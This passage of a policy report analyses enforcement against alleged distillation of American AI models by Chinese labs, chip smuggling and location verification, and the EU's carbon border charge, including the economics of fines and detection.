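The dates in the joint advisory are inconsistent. It lists twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. At least eight of them came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1, but those eight could not have been used to train the original versions, which made the company famous. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for free under a licence that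 allows almost any use.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. On Anthropic's count, that cost would be tiny. If each answer were 2,000 tokens long and cost $25 per million tokens, DeepSeek's 150,000 answers from Claude would have cost about $7,500. It may have taken far more from OpenAI, which has not published a count. The more important omission is what the American companies spent to make their models' answers worth copying. (DeepSeek had said from the start that the figure left out its own earlier experiments.)

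DeepSeek answered an earlier version of the accusation in 2025, during peer review of its R1 paper at *Nature*. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. But they acknowledged that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model might have learned from them indirectly. Their reply does not cover the later exchanges with Claude.

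The Chinese government responded the day after the September advisory. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning credited China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", according to *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026). The commerce ministry called the US claims groundless and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted on them, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*.

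### The objection that everyone does it

The commerce ministry also argued that distillation is a neutral technique used by developers around the world, including American ones. Anthropic agrees that it is common and legitimate. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run, and the s1 experiment was ordinary academic research.

The dispute is therefore about permission. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI prohibit customers from using outputs to build competing models, and this applies to American rivals as well as Chinese ones. The ministry accuses Washington of a double standard, but American labs have little need for false accounts to copy Chinese models, because many Chinese labs let anyone download theirs.

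Open publication also makes a ban on copying hard to enforce. If Alibaba trained a model on Claude's answers and then released it, a university or rival lab could gain some of Claude's abilities by training on that model's outputs. It would not need a Claude account, so it would break no agreement with Anthropic.

### Which laws apply?

Several American laws might cover unauthorised distillation, but they fit different parts of it.

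| Legal claim | Why it might succeed | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | The terms of use ban training rival models on outputs | A lab that used a reseller may deny that it agreed to them |
| Fraud or computer crime | False identities, stolen cards, new accounts after a ban | Prosecutors must tie the deception to particular people |
| Trade-secret theft | The law counts misrepresentation as an improper way to get a secret | Answers sold to the public are not secret, and reverse engineering is lawful |
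| Copyright infringement | The lab copies text word for word | US courts require a human author |
| Export violation | The answers transfer a valuable ability abroad | The chip rules cover hardware, not a model's ordinary answers |

Breach of contract is the most straightforward claim, but an American judgment is hard to enforce against a company with no assets outside China. It would matter more to Alibaba, whose shares trade in New York. Breaking a website's terms is probably not a computer crime in itself, because the Supreme Court read the main statute narrowly in 2021, though paying with a stolen card is plainly a crime.

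A trade-secret claim would be strongest for a model's hidden reasoning. Companies often show customers only a summary of this reasoning because the full version is useful for training other models. A lab that used deceptive prompts to extract the full version would have obtained something the company had tried to keep secret.

The House Select Committee on the CCP acknowledges that existing law does not always clearly cover such conduct. It asked Congress to define distillation through fraud or breach of terms as a "controlled technology transfer", which would bring it closer to export law. Breaking a company's terms of use would then be enough, so a company could change what counts as a controlled transfer by rewriting its terms.

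### What Washington changed in 2026

The White House set out its response on 23 April in a memo by Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director. The main measures were sharing information with companies, helping them coordinate their defences, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable, according to an account from Fudan University in Shanghai. The legal publication Lawfare welcomed the quick response but found the promised actions underwhelming.

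The September advisory went further by naming companies, but it created no new offence or penalty. The agencies advised American developers to look for abnormal patterns of use, share their findings with one another, and subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. An honest customer wrongly flagged as a distiller, such as a university, might then get worse answers without knowing why.

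The US government could also put the accused labs on the Entity List. It came close to listing DeepSeek but held back to avoid raising tensions with China, according to *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). By mid-October it had not listed any of the labs over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on the practice, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). Listing might not achieve much. BIS listed Zhipu, now also known as Z.AI, in January 2025, and the joint advisory accuses it of extracting billions of tokens by mid-2026.

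Morrison Foerster's list of changes in the November 2026 BIS rule includes no control on model outputs. So in December 2026, a Chinese lab that buys Claude's answers through a reseller still breaks Anthropic's terms, and perhaps fraud laws, but not the chip controls.

### Defences run by the companies

Smuggling a server creates customs and freight records, but when someone distils a model, only text crosses the border, mixed in with the ordinary traffic of millions of customers. The American company that provides the model holds most of the useful records, including account details, payments and the requests themselves. The government can demand these records, but it would first have to know which accounts to ask about.

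A model developer has a strong reason to look for distillers, because exposing one slows a competitor, even though the developer loses some sales. A cloud provider that exposes a Chinese tenant, by contrast, may lose its largest customer. An individual request often looks harmless, so developers search for thousands of similar requests spread across coordinated accounts. Resellers make this harder because they mix a distilling lab's requests with those of unrelated users.

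Companies can also make their models' answers less useful for distillation. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut distillers' data harvest by around 90 to 99%. According to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), these methods restrict access to Claude's reasoning.

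Anthropic can measure only the copying that it recognises. If distillers had switched to methods it could not detect, its figures would show the same fall. Even a real fall of 99% would still leave about 1.5 million of Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges, nearly twice the number of examples in DeepSeek's R1 experiment. But 1.5 million answers would be much less useful without the reasoning behind them.

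### How much of China's progress does copying explain?

The American agencies call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". Anthropic makes the milder claim that the companies' advances depend on it "in significant part". The Chinese government attributes the progress to China's own work.

The best evidence for a large effect is a delay at Z.AI after access became harder. The lab planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is one anonymous source, and models are often late for other reasons. But the lab had little to gain from admitting it, and the safeguards would not delay a developer that did not depend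 on American models' outputs.

Z.AI could still make progress without them, however. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). It credits a new design with making this model as good as others three or four times the size. If that is accurate, the lab found a way to use less computing power that did not come from copying answers.

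Moonshot's case shows how hard it is to separate distillation from access to chips. In July a White House official said the lab had built its Kimi K3 model with both banned Nvidia chips and distilled American models, but Nvidia's chief executive disputed that account (Stan, 2026, *White House*). By November, people familiar with Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times. That forecast implies that chips are the constraint, even though the joint advisory accuses Moonshot of taking a large amount of data from Claude Fable 5.

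A lab needs chips to train on the answers it collects, and good answers let it get more out of its chips. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because a lab with fewer chips can make less use of what it copies. This is right for large campaigns such as Alibaba's, but much less convincing for an experiment like s1, which needed 16 chips for less than half an hour.

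The evidence supports Anthropic's milder claim better than the agencies' stronger one. Distillation can bring a capable base model close to the level of its teacher at a small fraction of the usual cost, at least in areas such as mathematics. It does not explain how Chinese labs built capable base models. A clearer test would be to block the labs from using American models' answers while leaving their access to chips unchanged. But Anthropic announced its new safeguards only five weeks before BIS restricted rented computing, so if Chinese releases slow in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure was responsible.

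## What can enforcement agencies see?

Anthropic could count the distillers' requests because they arrived on its own servers. Customs officers and export-control agents rarely see evasion so directly. How much they can learn about each route depends on whether anything physical crosses their border, whether there is an accurate record that they can demand, whether testing an object can expose a false claim about it, and who holds the evidence.

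| Route | Does anything cross the agency's own border? | Is a truthful record within its reach? | Can a physical test expose the lie? | Who holds the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource shuffling | Yes, the clean goods | Yes for those goods, but not for the ones sold elsewhere | No, because nobody has lied | The exporter and its other customers |
| False emissions figures | Yes | Partly: importers can get mill certificates, but the plant's meters are abroad | Yes for the grade, rarely for the plant | The plant, its verifier and the importer |
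| Rerouted or altered goods | Yes | Partly: EU customs entries, but foreign ones only with help | Yes for an altered product, rarely for its origin | Mills, shipping firms and foreign customs offices |
| Chip smuggling | Only if the chips pass through the United States | Partly: serial numbers and dollar payments, but not the last leg | Yes, if an inspector can reach the machines | The seller, the declared buyer, freight firms and the final customer |
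| Remote access | No | Only if the cloud company is American or cooperates | No, because the chips are where they should be | The cloud company |
| Distillation | No, only text | Yes, the model developer's logs | No | The American developer and the lab |

Smuggling is the hardest to classify. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner (2026, *Should We Track AI Chips?*) that American agents struggle to detect diversion partly because the chips are made abroad. A chip can go from Taiwan to Malaysia to China without an American customs officer seeing it. Even when servers leave from the United States, as many of Company-1's did, an officer at the port sees genuine machines and papers that name a real company, because the lie is about what the buyer will do with the machines afterwards.

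A physical test works well for detecting chip smuggling if the inspector chooses which machines to test. Suppose 90% of the servers in a warehouse are replicas. An inspector who switches on three at random has a 99.9% chance of finding at least one replica. If only 10% are replicas, that chance falls to 27%, and the inspector needs about 20 tests to raise it to 88%. The test would not detect remote access, because the chips would be real and in place no matter who was using them.

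Imports just under the 50-tonne threshold still appear in customs records, even though the importer files no CBAM declaration. During the reporting period, the European Commission compared customs records with its CBAM registry and could identify importers who had failed to report.

### The importer has to ask

An importer can't sell its steel in the EU until customs officers release it, and if it imports more than 50 tonnes a year, it needs authorised status first. The authorities can therefore demand proof before they grant that status or release the steel.

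Default values help carbon border authorities by letting them collect the charge without knowing a cargo's true emissions. Suppose a cargo of steel has emissions of 1.2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne, the default is 2.2, and a certificate costs €80. An importer who cannot show which plant made the steel pays €80 a tonne more than one who can, so importers have a reason to trace the steel themselves and officials don't have to. Once certificates are on sale, declarants must also hold enough to cover at least half of what they owe, so the authorities will have part of the money before anyone checks a declaration.

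American chip exporters are in a similar position when they need a licence. BIS can refuse the application, demand laboratory tests or ask for a list of remote users, as it does for the H200. Smugglers avoided this by naming buyers in countries where no licence was needed. Since November 2026, BIS has required licences for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, so more exporters have to apply.

A steel importer has to show how much carbon a furnace emitted last year, and can use fuel bills and meter readings to do it. A chip exporter, however, has to show what a buyer will do with the chips next year, and can offer at best the buyer's promise and some evidence that the buyer is trustworthy. Even a buyer who makes the promise sincerely may break it later.

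After a chip is exported, BIS has no equivalent of the default values used in carbon border charges. It can't presume that a server in Johor has gone to Shenzhen and bill someone on that basis. It has to find evidence, usually in a country where its agents have no police powers. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers in *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS had no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

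The EU controls its border, so it will receive evidence about every large consignment. Some of that evidence may be false, because the plants pay their own verifiers.

### When every document is true

This advantage may be of little use against resource shuffling, because the importer can give the authorities everything they ask for. The correct furnace is listed on the mill certificate, the verifier has measured its emissions properly, and the goods match the customs papers.

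The EU's rules for imported electricity show how far stricter proof can help. For steel the default is optional, but for electricity it applies unless the importer meets five conditions, which the European Commission lists:

- The importer has a contract to buy the power from a producer outside the EU.
- The plant connects directly to the EU grid, or the importer can show that no physical congestion stood in the way.
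- The plant emits no more than 550 grams of fossil CO2 per kilowatt-hour, which rules out ordinary coal plants.
- The grid operators have reserved cross-border capacity for the power, in the same hour that the plant generates it.
- An accredited verifier certifies all this and receives reports at least monthly.

Suppose a hydropower plant in the Balkans sells 100,000 megawatt-hours to an EU importer. At an illustrative default of 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour and €80 a certificate, the importer owes €7.2 million, or nothing if it meets the five conditions.

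Yet the importer could meet all five conditions if the hydropower had previously supplied a nearby town and a coal plant now supplied the town instead. The conditions establish that the power came from the dam, but not that anyone generated more clean power than before. They still make shuffling much harder than it was in California, because the plant has to be running and the cable has to have room in the same hour. In California, an importer could often rely on a contract alone. The conditions also exclude some honest trade in clean power, and the Commission's 2025 proposal would revise three of them. Imports from countries outside the EU's carbon market supplied only about 1.3% of EU electricity consumption in 2024, so little electricity is at stake.

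To detect shuffling, an official has to compare what an exporter sent to Europe with what it would have sent without the charge, which no document records. The closest substitute is the data importers filed during the reporting period, before the charge began. If the average emissions declared for a country's steel fell from 1.5 tonnes of CO2 per tonne to 0.7 after January 2026, and the country had built no new electric furnaces, shuffling would be a likely explanation, but false declarations would produce the same fall. The earlier figures are also an unreliable baseline, because nobody had to verify them and exporters already knew the charge was coming.

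### Staff and money

In each member state, a national CBAM authority reviews declarations and investigates suspicious ones, while customs officers deal with the goods. The European Commission runs the registry, makes risk-based checks on certificates and can review declarations itself. Before the charge began, researchers interviewed national officials for the Commission and estimated the annual cost of this work in a single country.

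| Annual cost in one country | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| National CBAM authority, total | €1.06 million | €2.33 million |
| of which reviewing declarations | €244,000 | €347,000 |
| of which investigations and penalties | €146,000 | €463,000 |
| Customs authority, total | €22,000 | €2.99 million |
| of which investigations | €1,000 | €920,000 |

At an illustrative €70,000 a person, the national authority with the lowest spending would have three or four people reviewing declarations and two investigating. If all 27 authorities spent amounts in this range, they would together spend €29 million to €63 million a year. The true total may be lower, because the interviewers gave priority to countries with large imports. Companies expected to spend €76 million to €371 million a year on complying, more than the authorities would spend on checking them, which is roughly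 what one would expect when importers have to supply the proof.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces the chip controls, had a budget of about $191 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026. That money covers licensing and enforcement for everything BIS controls, including machine tools, aircraft parts and chemicals. Only about a dozen of its several hundred staff work abroad as export control officers.

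Those officers carry out many of the agency's end-use checks, which are visits to see whether a buyer has the goods and how it uses them. BIS completes roughly 1,000 to 1,500 checks a year across all goods and countries. If a dozen officers did 1,200 of them, each would do about two a week. In 2023 a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia, the region where Company-1 and Megaspeed were buying servers. BIS also needs the host government's consent to visit, and in China the commerce ministry can delay or refuse it.

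Company-1's purchases alone were worth about 13 times the BIS budget for 2025. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* goes too far in concluding that such limited resources have made cracking down on smuggling almost impossible, given the prosecutions of 2026, though most of the chips in those cases had gone before anyone brought charges. The budget also excludes the work of the FBI, Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies. Besides end-use checks, BIS finds leads in trade and licensing data, intelligence reports, industry tips and companies' disclosures of their own violations, according to Tavenner.

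With so few people, agents have to concentrate on shipments they already suspect. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) cites an August 2025 Reuters report that American authorities had secretly put tracking devices in some high-risk chip shipments. A tracker can follow a server across several borders without help from the governments on the way. But a tracker hidden in the packaging stops being useful when somebody repacks the server, as a logistics firm allegedly did with Company-1's servers.

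### Comparing two countries' records

Comparing customs statistics is a cheaper way to look for suspicious trade. For most shipments, the exporting country records the goods when they leave and the importing country records them when they arrive. If the two records differ by more than freight costs and ordinary mistakes would explain, someone may have lied to customs in one of the countries.

The economists Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei used this to measure tax evasion in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion* (2004). They compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China in the late 1990s with China's recorded imports from Hong Kong, product by product, and calculated:

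**Evasion gap = ln(exports recorded by Hong Kong) − ln(imports recorded by China)**

The gap between Hong Kong's recorded exports to China and China's recorded imports from Hong Kong was about 3% larger for each extra percentage point of Chinese import tax. If the two sets of records matched for a product with a 20% tax, China would record only about 74% of Hong Kong's figure for a similar product with a 30% tax. Some importers understated the value of heavily taxed products. The gap was also larger when closely related products had lower taxes, which suggests that other importers declared heavily taxed products as lightly taxed ones.

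A gap between the export and import records for one product proves little, because goods may arrive in a different month or go on to another country. These problems would not normally be worse for products with higher tax rates, so gaps that grow with the tax rate are much better evidence of evasion than any single gap. The method also needs one of the two records to be accurate. Hong Kong charged no duty on these exports, so sellers had little reason to lie to its customs officers.

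#### Steel

CBAM gives importers a reason to declare steel under an uncharged customs code instead of a charged one, and trade statistics can reveal this. Suppose an exporting country records exports to the EU of 100,000 tonnes of wire and 20,000 tonnes of springs, while the EU records imports of 85,000 tonnes of wire and 35,000 tonnes of springs. Importers may have declared 15,000 tonnes of wire as springs. At 2.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of wire, that would save them about €760,000 in 2026 and €2.4 million in 2034. Comparing weights would work better than comparing values, because the charge depends on weight and freight costs distort values.

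The same comparison can expose a false country of origin if country A records steel leaving for the EU that the EU records as coming from country B. It is less useful if A's records show only that the steel went to B. It can't expose shuffling or a false claim about which plant made the steel, because the product, weight and country are correct, so the two countries' records agree.

#### Chips

Comparing one country's recorded exports with another's recorded imports works badly for chips. Customs codes don't separate a server full of H100s from many less powerful servers. Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025, so a smuggler has a reason to misdescribe the goods when they leave Malaysia. Beijing's limits on Nvidia imports now give the Chinese buyer a reason to misdescribe them on arrival. If both give the same false description, the records show no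 gap.

Comparing records works much better for a single company. Megaspeed's missing processors, for example, are the gap between import records and Nvidia's own count. With a registry of serial numbers, BIS could make the same comparison for every large buyer, as long as it had a trustworthy way to count the chips at their destination.

### Chips that report where they are

AI chips could help agencies count them by showing, over the internet, roughly where they are. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, favours estimating location from how long a chip takes to answer a message.

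A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows which chip answered, and the random number prevents anyone from preparing the answer in advance. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time taken puts a limit on the distance:

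**Greatest possible distance = (round-trip time − shortest time the chip needs to sign) × 200 km per millisecond ÷ 2**

Suppose a landmark server in Singapore checks the location of a chip that should be in Johor, just across the strait. The chip's signed reply arrives after 12 milliseconds, and signing takes at least 2. That leaves at most 10 milliseconds for the signal to travel there and back, so the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds plus the signing time.

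Cables take detours and equipment adds delays, so the chip is usually much closer than the limit. This makes the method far less precise than GPS, but IAPS considers it precise enough for export controls and harder to fake. GPS can be faked with a nearby transmitter that imitates the satellite signal. A smuggler can delay a chip's answer to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the answer travel faster than light.

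Precision matters more near China. Taipei is only about 250 kilometres from the Chinese city of Fuzhou, so an answer from Fuzhou could reach Taipei in 2.5 milliseconds plus the signing time. A busy network could delay an answer from a chip that is in Taipei by that much. The agency would need several landmarks near the declared site, and it would have to repeat its measurements and use the fastest.

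#### What can go wrong

The calculation assumes that only the chip has its secret key. If someone extracted the key, another device near the landmark could answer in the chip's place. Someone might also tamper with the chip's software or with the landmark. Security therefore depends more on how well the manufacturer protects the key than on the precision of the clock.

A chip may also fail to respond. It could be in China behind a firewall, or it could be in a crate, under repair or in a secure data centre with no internet connection. Suppose a million chips are abroad, smugglers have taken 5% of them, and none of those respond. If 2% of the legitimate chips also fail to respond in a given month, 69,000 chips will be unresponsive, and 28% of those will be legitimate. If smugglers have taken only 1%, two-thirds of the unresponsive chips will be legitimate. These rates are invented, but they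 show why a missing response is a reason to investigate but not proof of smuggling. Agents could look for clusters, since 2,000 chips from one order that all stop responding in the same week probably haven't all broken down.

BIS could go further by presuming that a chip that stops reporting is missing, and barring its owner from buying more until the owner proves it isn't. This would be the closest equivalent in chip controls to CBAM's default value. Like BIS's threat against unlicensed data centres, it would work only on owners who wanted more chips.

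Confirming a chip's location also doesn't reveal who is using it. Tech Policy Press published the objection that a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or a group with ties to China. Location checks can help BIS detect smuggling, but it still needs the cloud company's customer records to identify who is using chips remotely.

CSET's researchers compared location checks with the alternatives, judging whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. According to Tavenner, only physical inspections and timed messages met all four criteria. Video inspections, inspections by mail, inventory software and GPS did not. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed messages did. The simulations depend on the researchers' assumptions about costs and about how often smugglers defeat the check,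 but the result held in every scenario, so it doesn't rest on a single favorable assumption. Feldgoise still recommends inspections for following up on suspicious results.

The dummy servers in the Supermicro case could not have answered timed messages, because replicas have no working chips to sign a reply.

### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia had commercial reasons to resist tracking. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company over suspected tracking features in its H20 chip, and Nvidia replied that its chips contained no back doors or kill switches. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called proposed tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

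Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of chip-tracking requirements, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they had never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. Bloomberg reported that this was a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls (cited in Stanciuc 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'*). Three days after the announcement, Jensen Huang told a Senate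 committee under oath that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In his written statement, he said that no company could stop smuggling alone (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips at the time, fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported. The new requirement will raise that number, but it applies to neoclouds, and a smuggler can pose as another kind of business. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software uses communication delays as well as data from the servers, which would bring it close to the method CSET favours. If it relied mainly on data from customers' own servers, it would be closer to the inventory software that CSET's researchers considered insecure.

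### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of location check. Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster lead the bill in the House and Senator Tom Cotton leads it in the Senate, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the chip security bill on 26 March 2026. Headlines said that it had advanced in the House, but the full House had not voted on it. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reports a voice vote in the committee, while the recorded tally was 42 to 0. Both may be right, because committees often take a voice vote first and a recorded one later in the day.

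Supporters then tried to attach the act to the annual defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported in July that the Senate's version would include it, along with two other bills on chips for China. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. So in early December 2026 the act was close to passing but not yet law.

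The committee's version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them. Besides timed messages, the US House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) allows periodic audits at the buyer's site, periodic certifications by an American company that controls the chips, and other methods that the department approves, so the department could choose a strong method or a weak one.

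Periodic audits would be a weak choice if buyers knew when to expect them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) points out that the Act's text does not require inspections to be random, so a buyer could prepare for them. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the alleged use of dummy servers in the Supermicro case supports the point.

Critics also object to how Congress is passing the bill. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that using the defence bill has stifled debate on a new kind of control. Some details were still unsettled as late as June, when Huizenga (2026) drafted an amendment that begins with an assessment of possible mechanisms and of incentives for companies to adopt them. This could mean a slower start than the committee's version. If the final law keeps the one-year deadline and the president signs it in December 2026,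 the department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement. Smugglers whose chips are already in China would have no reason to install the software.

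## Do penalties and wider rules stop evasion or move it elsewhere?

A location check or a mill certificate may expose one evader, but whether it discourages the next depends on what exposure costs. The economist Gary Becker set out the standard way to think about this in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He treated a potential offender as someone weighing a gamble, who breaks the rule when:

**Gain from the offence > chance of detection × loss if detected**

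On this view, a €1,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection deters about as well as a €200 fine with a 50% chance, because both cost the offender €100 on average.

### The price of a missing certificate

Suppose an importer hides one tonne of CO2 when a certificate costs €80. If officials find out, it must buy the missing certificate and pay a fine. If the fine is €100, it would pay €180 in total. Hiding the tonne therefore saves money on average if the chance of detection is below 80 ÷ 180, or 44%.

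The fine in force is somewhat higher than that. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/2083 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) sets the fine for each missing certificate equal to the penalty in the EU's own carbon market, which started at €100 and rises with inflation. Greenly, a carbon-accounting company, puts it at about €118 for 2026, which would lower the break-even chance to 40%. The European Commission set the certificate price for the first quarter of 2026 at €75.36, slightly below €80, which lowers the break-even chance further, to 39%.

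The fine covers false figures as well as unpaid bills, because it applies when an importer surrenders too few certificates for the emissions embedded in its goods, whatever it declared. Authorities may reduce the fine if a plant or verifier supplied the wrong information, which implies that wrong figures can be fined.

An importer who gives a false figure can also lose more than they hid, because the authority recalculates the bill using default values. For example, if steel has actual emissions of 2.0 tonnes of CO2 per tonne and a default of 2.2, an importer who declares 1.2 saves €64 per tonne of steel. If caught, they are one certificate short and lose €198, so the lie pays off only if the chance of detection is below 32%. An importer who declares 1.9 saves €8 but risks about €59, so the chance of detection must be below 13%. Small lies are therefore less worthwhile than large ones, unless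 officials are much less likely to notice them.

The fine is tied to inflation rather than the carbon price, so it deters less as carbon gets more expensive. With a fine of €118, evasion is profitable if the chance of being caught is below 25% when a certificate costs €40, but below 58% when it costs €160.

Importers who go over 50 tonnes without authorisation face a harsher penalty. Under the original 2023 regulation, they pay three to five times the normal fine on all their emissions for the year, but they no longer have to buy the certificates. At €354 to €590 a tonne, evasion stops being profitable once the chance of detection reaches somewhere between 14% and 23%. If officials decide that a trader split its imports artificially, they can disregard the split and treat it as a serious infringement, and the trader can lose its authorised status as a result. The Commission also sends national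 authorities a list of importers that have passed 90% of the threshold, but a group of companies importing 44 tonnes each would not be on it.

Nobody yet knows what share of false declarations officials will detect. If it were 25%, the figure Epoch AI uses for tax evasion, hiding a tonne would earn about €30 on average. But people pay taxes for reasons other than financial gain, and they cheat much less when someone else reports the same figure, so this profit doesn't mean that most importers will cheat. The US Internal Revenue Service estimates that Americans fail to report about 1% of their wages, which employers report separately, but about 55% of the income that nobody else reports. Mill certificates could reduce cheating on steel in the same way.

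A fine also does little to deter a company with no assets. National authorities must already demand a bank guarantee from applicants less than two financial years old, but the guarantee covers only the certificates the applicants expect to owe, not any fine. The European Commission proposed letting authorities demand guarantees from other importers too, and draw on those guarantees when an importer holds too few certificates.

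### Fines for chip smuggling

The gains from smuggling chips are much larger. Suppose a smuggler buys $1 million of servers and resells them in China at a premium of 50% or 100%. The table shows how large the loss from being caught would have to be to make the trade unprofitable, ignoring freight and brokers' fees.

| Resale premium | Profit | Loss needed at 25% detection | Loss needed at 10% detection |
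|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $500,000 | $2 million | $5 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $4 million | $10 million |

Alvarez & Marsal's *AI Technology Export Enforcement* (2026), an alert from a consulting firm, puts the maximum civil fine at about $374,000 per violation. BIS can instead impose a fine of twice the transaction's value if that is more, which would be $2 million here. A fine of that size matches the smallest loss in the table but falls short of the other three. If a court also confiscated the sale proceeds, the total loss would be $3.5 million to $4 million. That would be enough at 25% detection, though only just for the higher premium, but far too little at 10%.

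The chance of being fined must be lower than these detection rates, because they include smuggling that only journalists uncover, and a newspaper story does not by itself lead to a fine.

David Peters, the head of enforcement at BIS, told Congress in February 2026 that companies too often treat its penalties as "a mere cost of doing business". He asked for a cap closer to the $1.2 million per violation that applies to arms exports. For AI servers this would change little. The current cap exceeds twice the transaction value only for sales below $187,000, which is less than the price of one server in the EarthMade case. A cap of $1.2 million would matter for sales below $600,000, or about two servers. Raising the multiple from two to five would do much more to deter large shipments. (BIS can sometimes count one shipment as several violations, which makes the cap more useful than this suggests.)

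The largest recent penalties went to established companies. Miller & Chevalier describes three:

| Company | Penalty | What it exported |
|---|---|---|
| Applied Materials | About $252 million | Chipmaking equipment |
| Cadence | $140 million, including criminal penalties and forfeiture | Chip design tools |
| Bosch | About $36 million | Sensors and automotive software |

Applied Materials paid the legal maximum, so the sales were worth about $126 million. None of the three cases involved smuggled AI chips, and fines probably deter companies like these more than they deter smugglers. A server maker earns an ordinary profit on a sale, not the black-market premium. If its margin is 10%, it makes $100,000 on $1 million of servers, and the maximum fine outweighs that profit if the chance of detection is above 5%. A server maker also has assets the government can seize and shareholders who may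 sue. Investors filed a class action against Supermicro within about a week of its co-founder's indictment, according to Alvarez & Marsal.

Large fines should therefore make manufacturers check their customers more carefully, if manufacturers expect BIS to impose them. But the House Select Committee on the CCP wrote in April 2026 that exporters were neglecting these checks because they knew civil penalties were tightly capped. It proposed making chief executives personally certify high-risk licence applications.

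### What prison and lost export rights add

A smuggler can pay a fine out of earlier profits or leave it with an empty shell company, but must serve a prison sentence in person. US export law allows up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation. Even a small chance of prison should outweigh a lot of money for a senior executive such as Liaw, who had a career and a public reputation to lose.

Prison deters only people whom the United States can arrest, and two of the four men charged in the Supermicro case, Chang and Shao, are fugitives. Punishment is also slow. A judge will sentence Sun in September 2027, more than two years after the shipments that prosecutors have put a specific value on. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that the certainty of being caught deters crime better than the length of the sentence. If that holds for smuggling,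 more investigators would help more than longer prison terms. BIS has asked for another $215 million for fiscal year 2027, which Miller & Chevalier says would more than double its enforcement team. BIS also wants ten years to bring a case instead of five, so that smuggling discovered late could still be punished.

BIS can also issue a denial order, which bars a company from buying American goods and bars others from supplying it. But a penalty severe enough to destroy a large company is hard for a government to keep in place. In April 2018 BIS issued a denial order against ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that had broken an earlier settlement over sales to Iran and North Korea. ZTE had kept operating after a fine of more than $800 million the year before, but within about a month of the order it said it had stopped its main operations, because it could not make its products without American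 parts. President Trump then intervened on ZTE's behalf, and BIS lifted the order in July in return for another $1 billion and new management.

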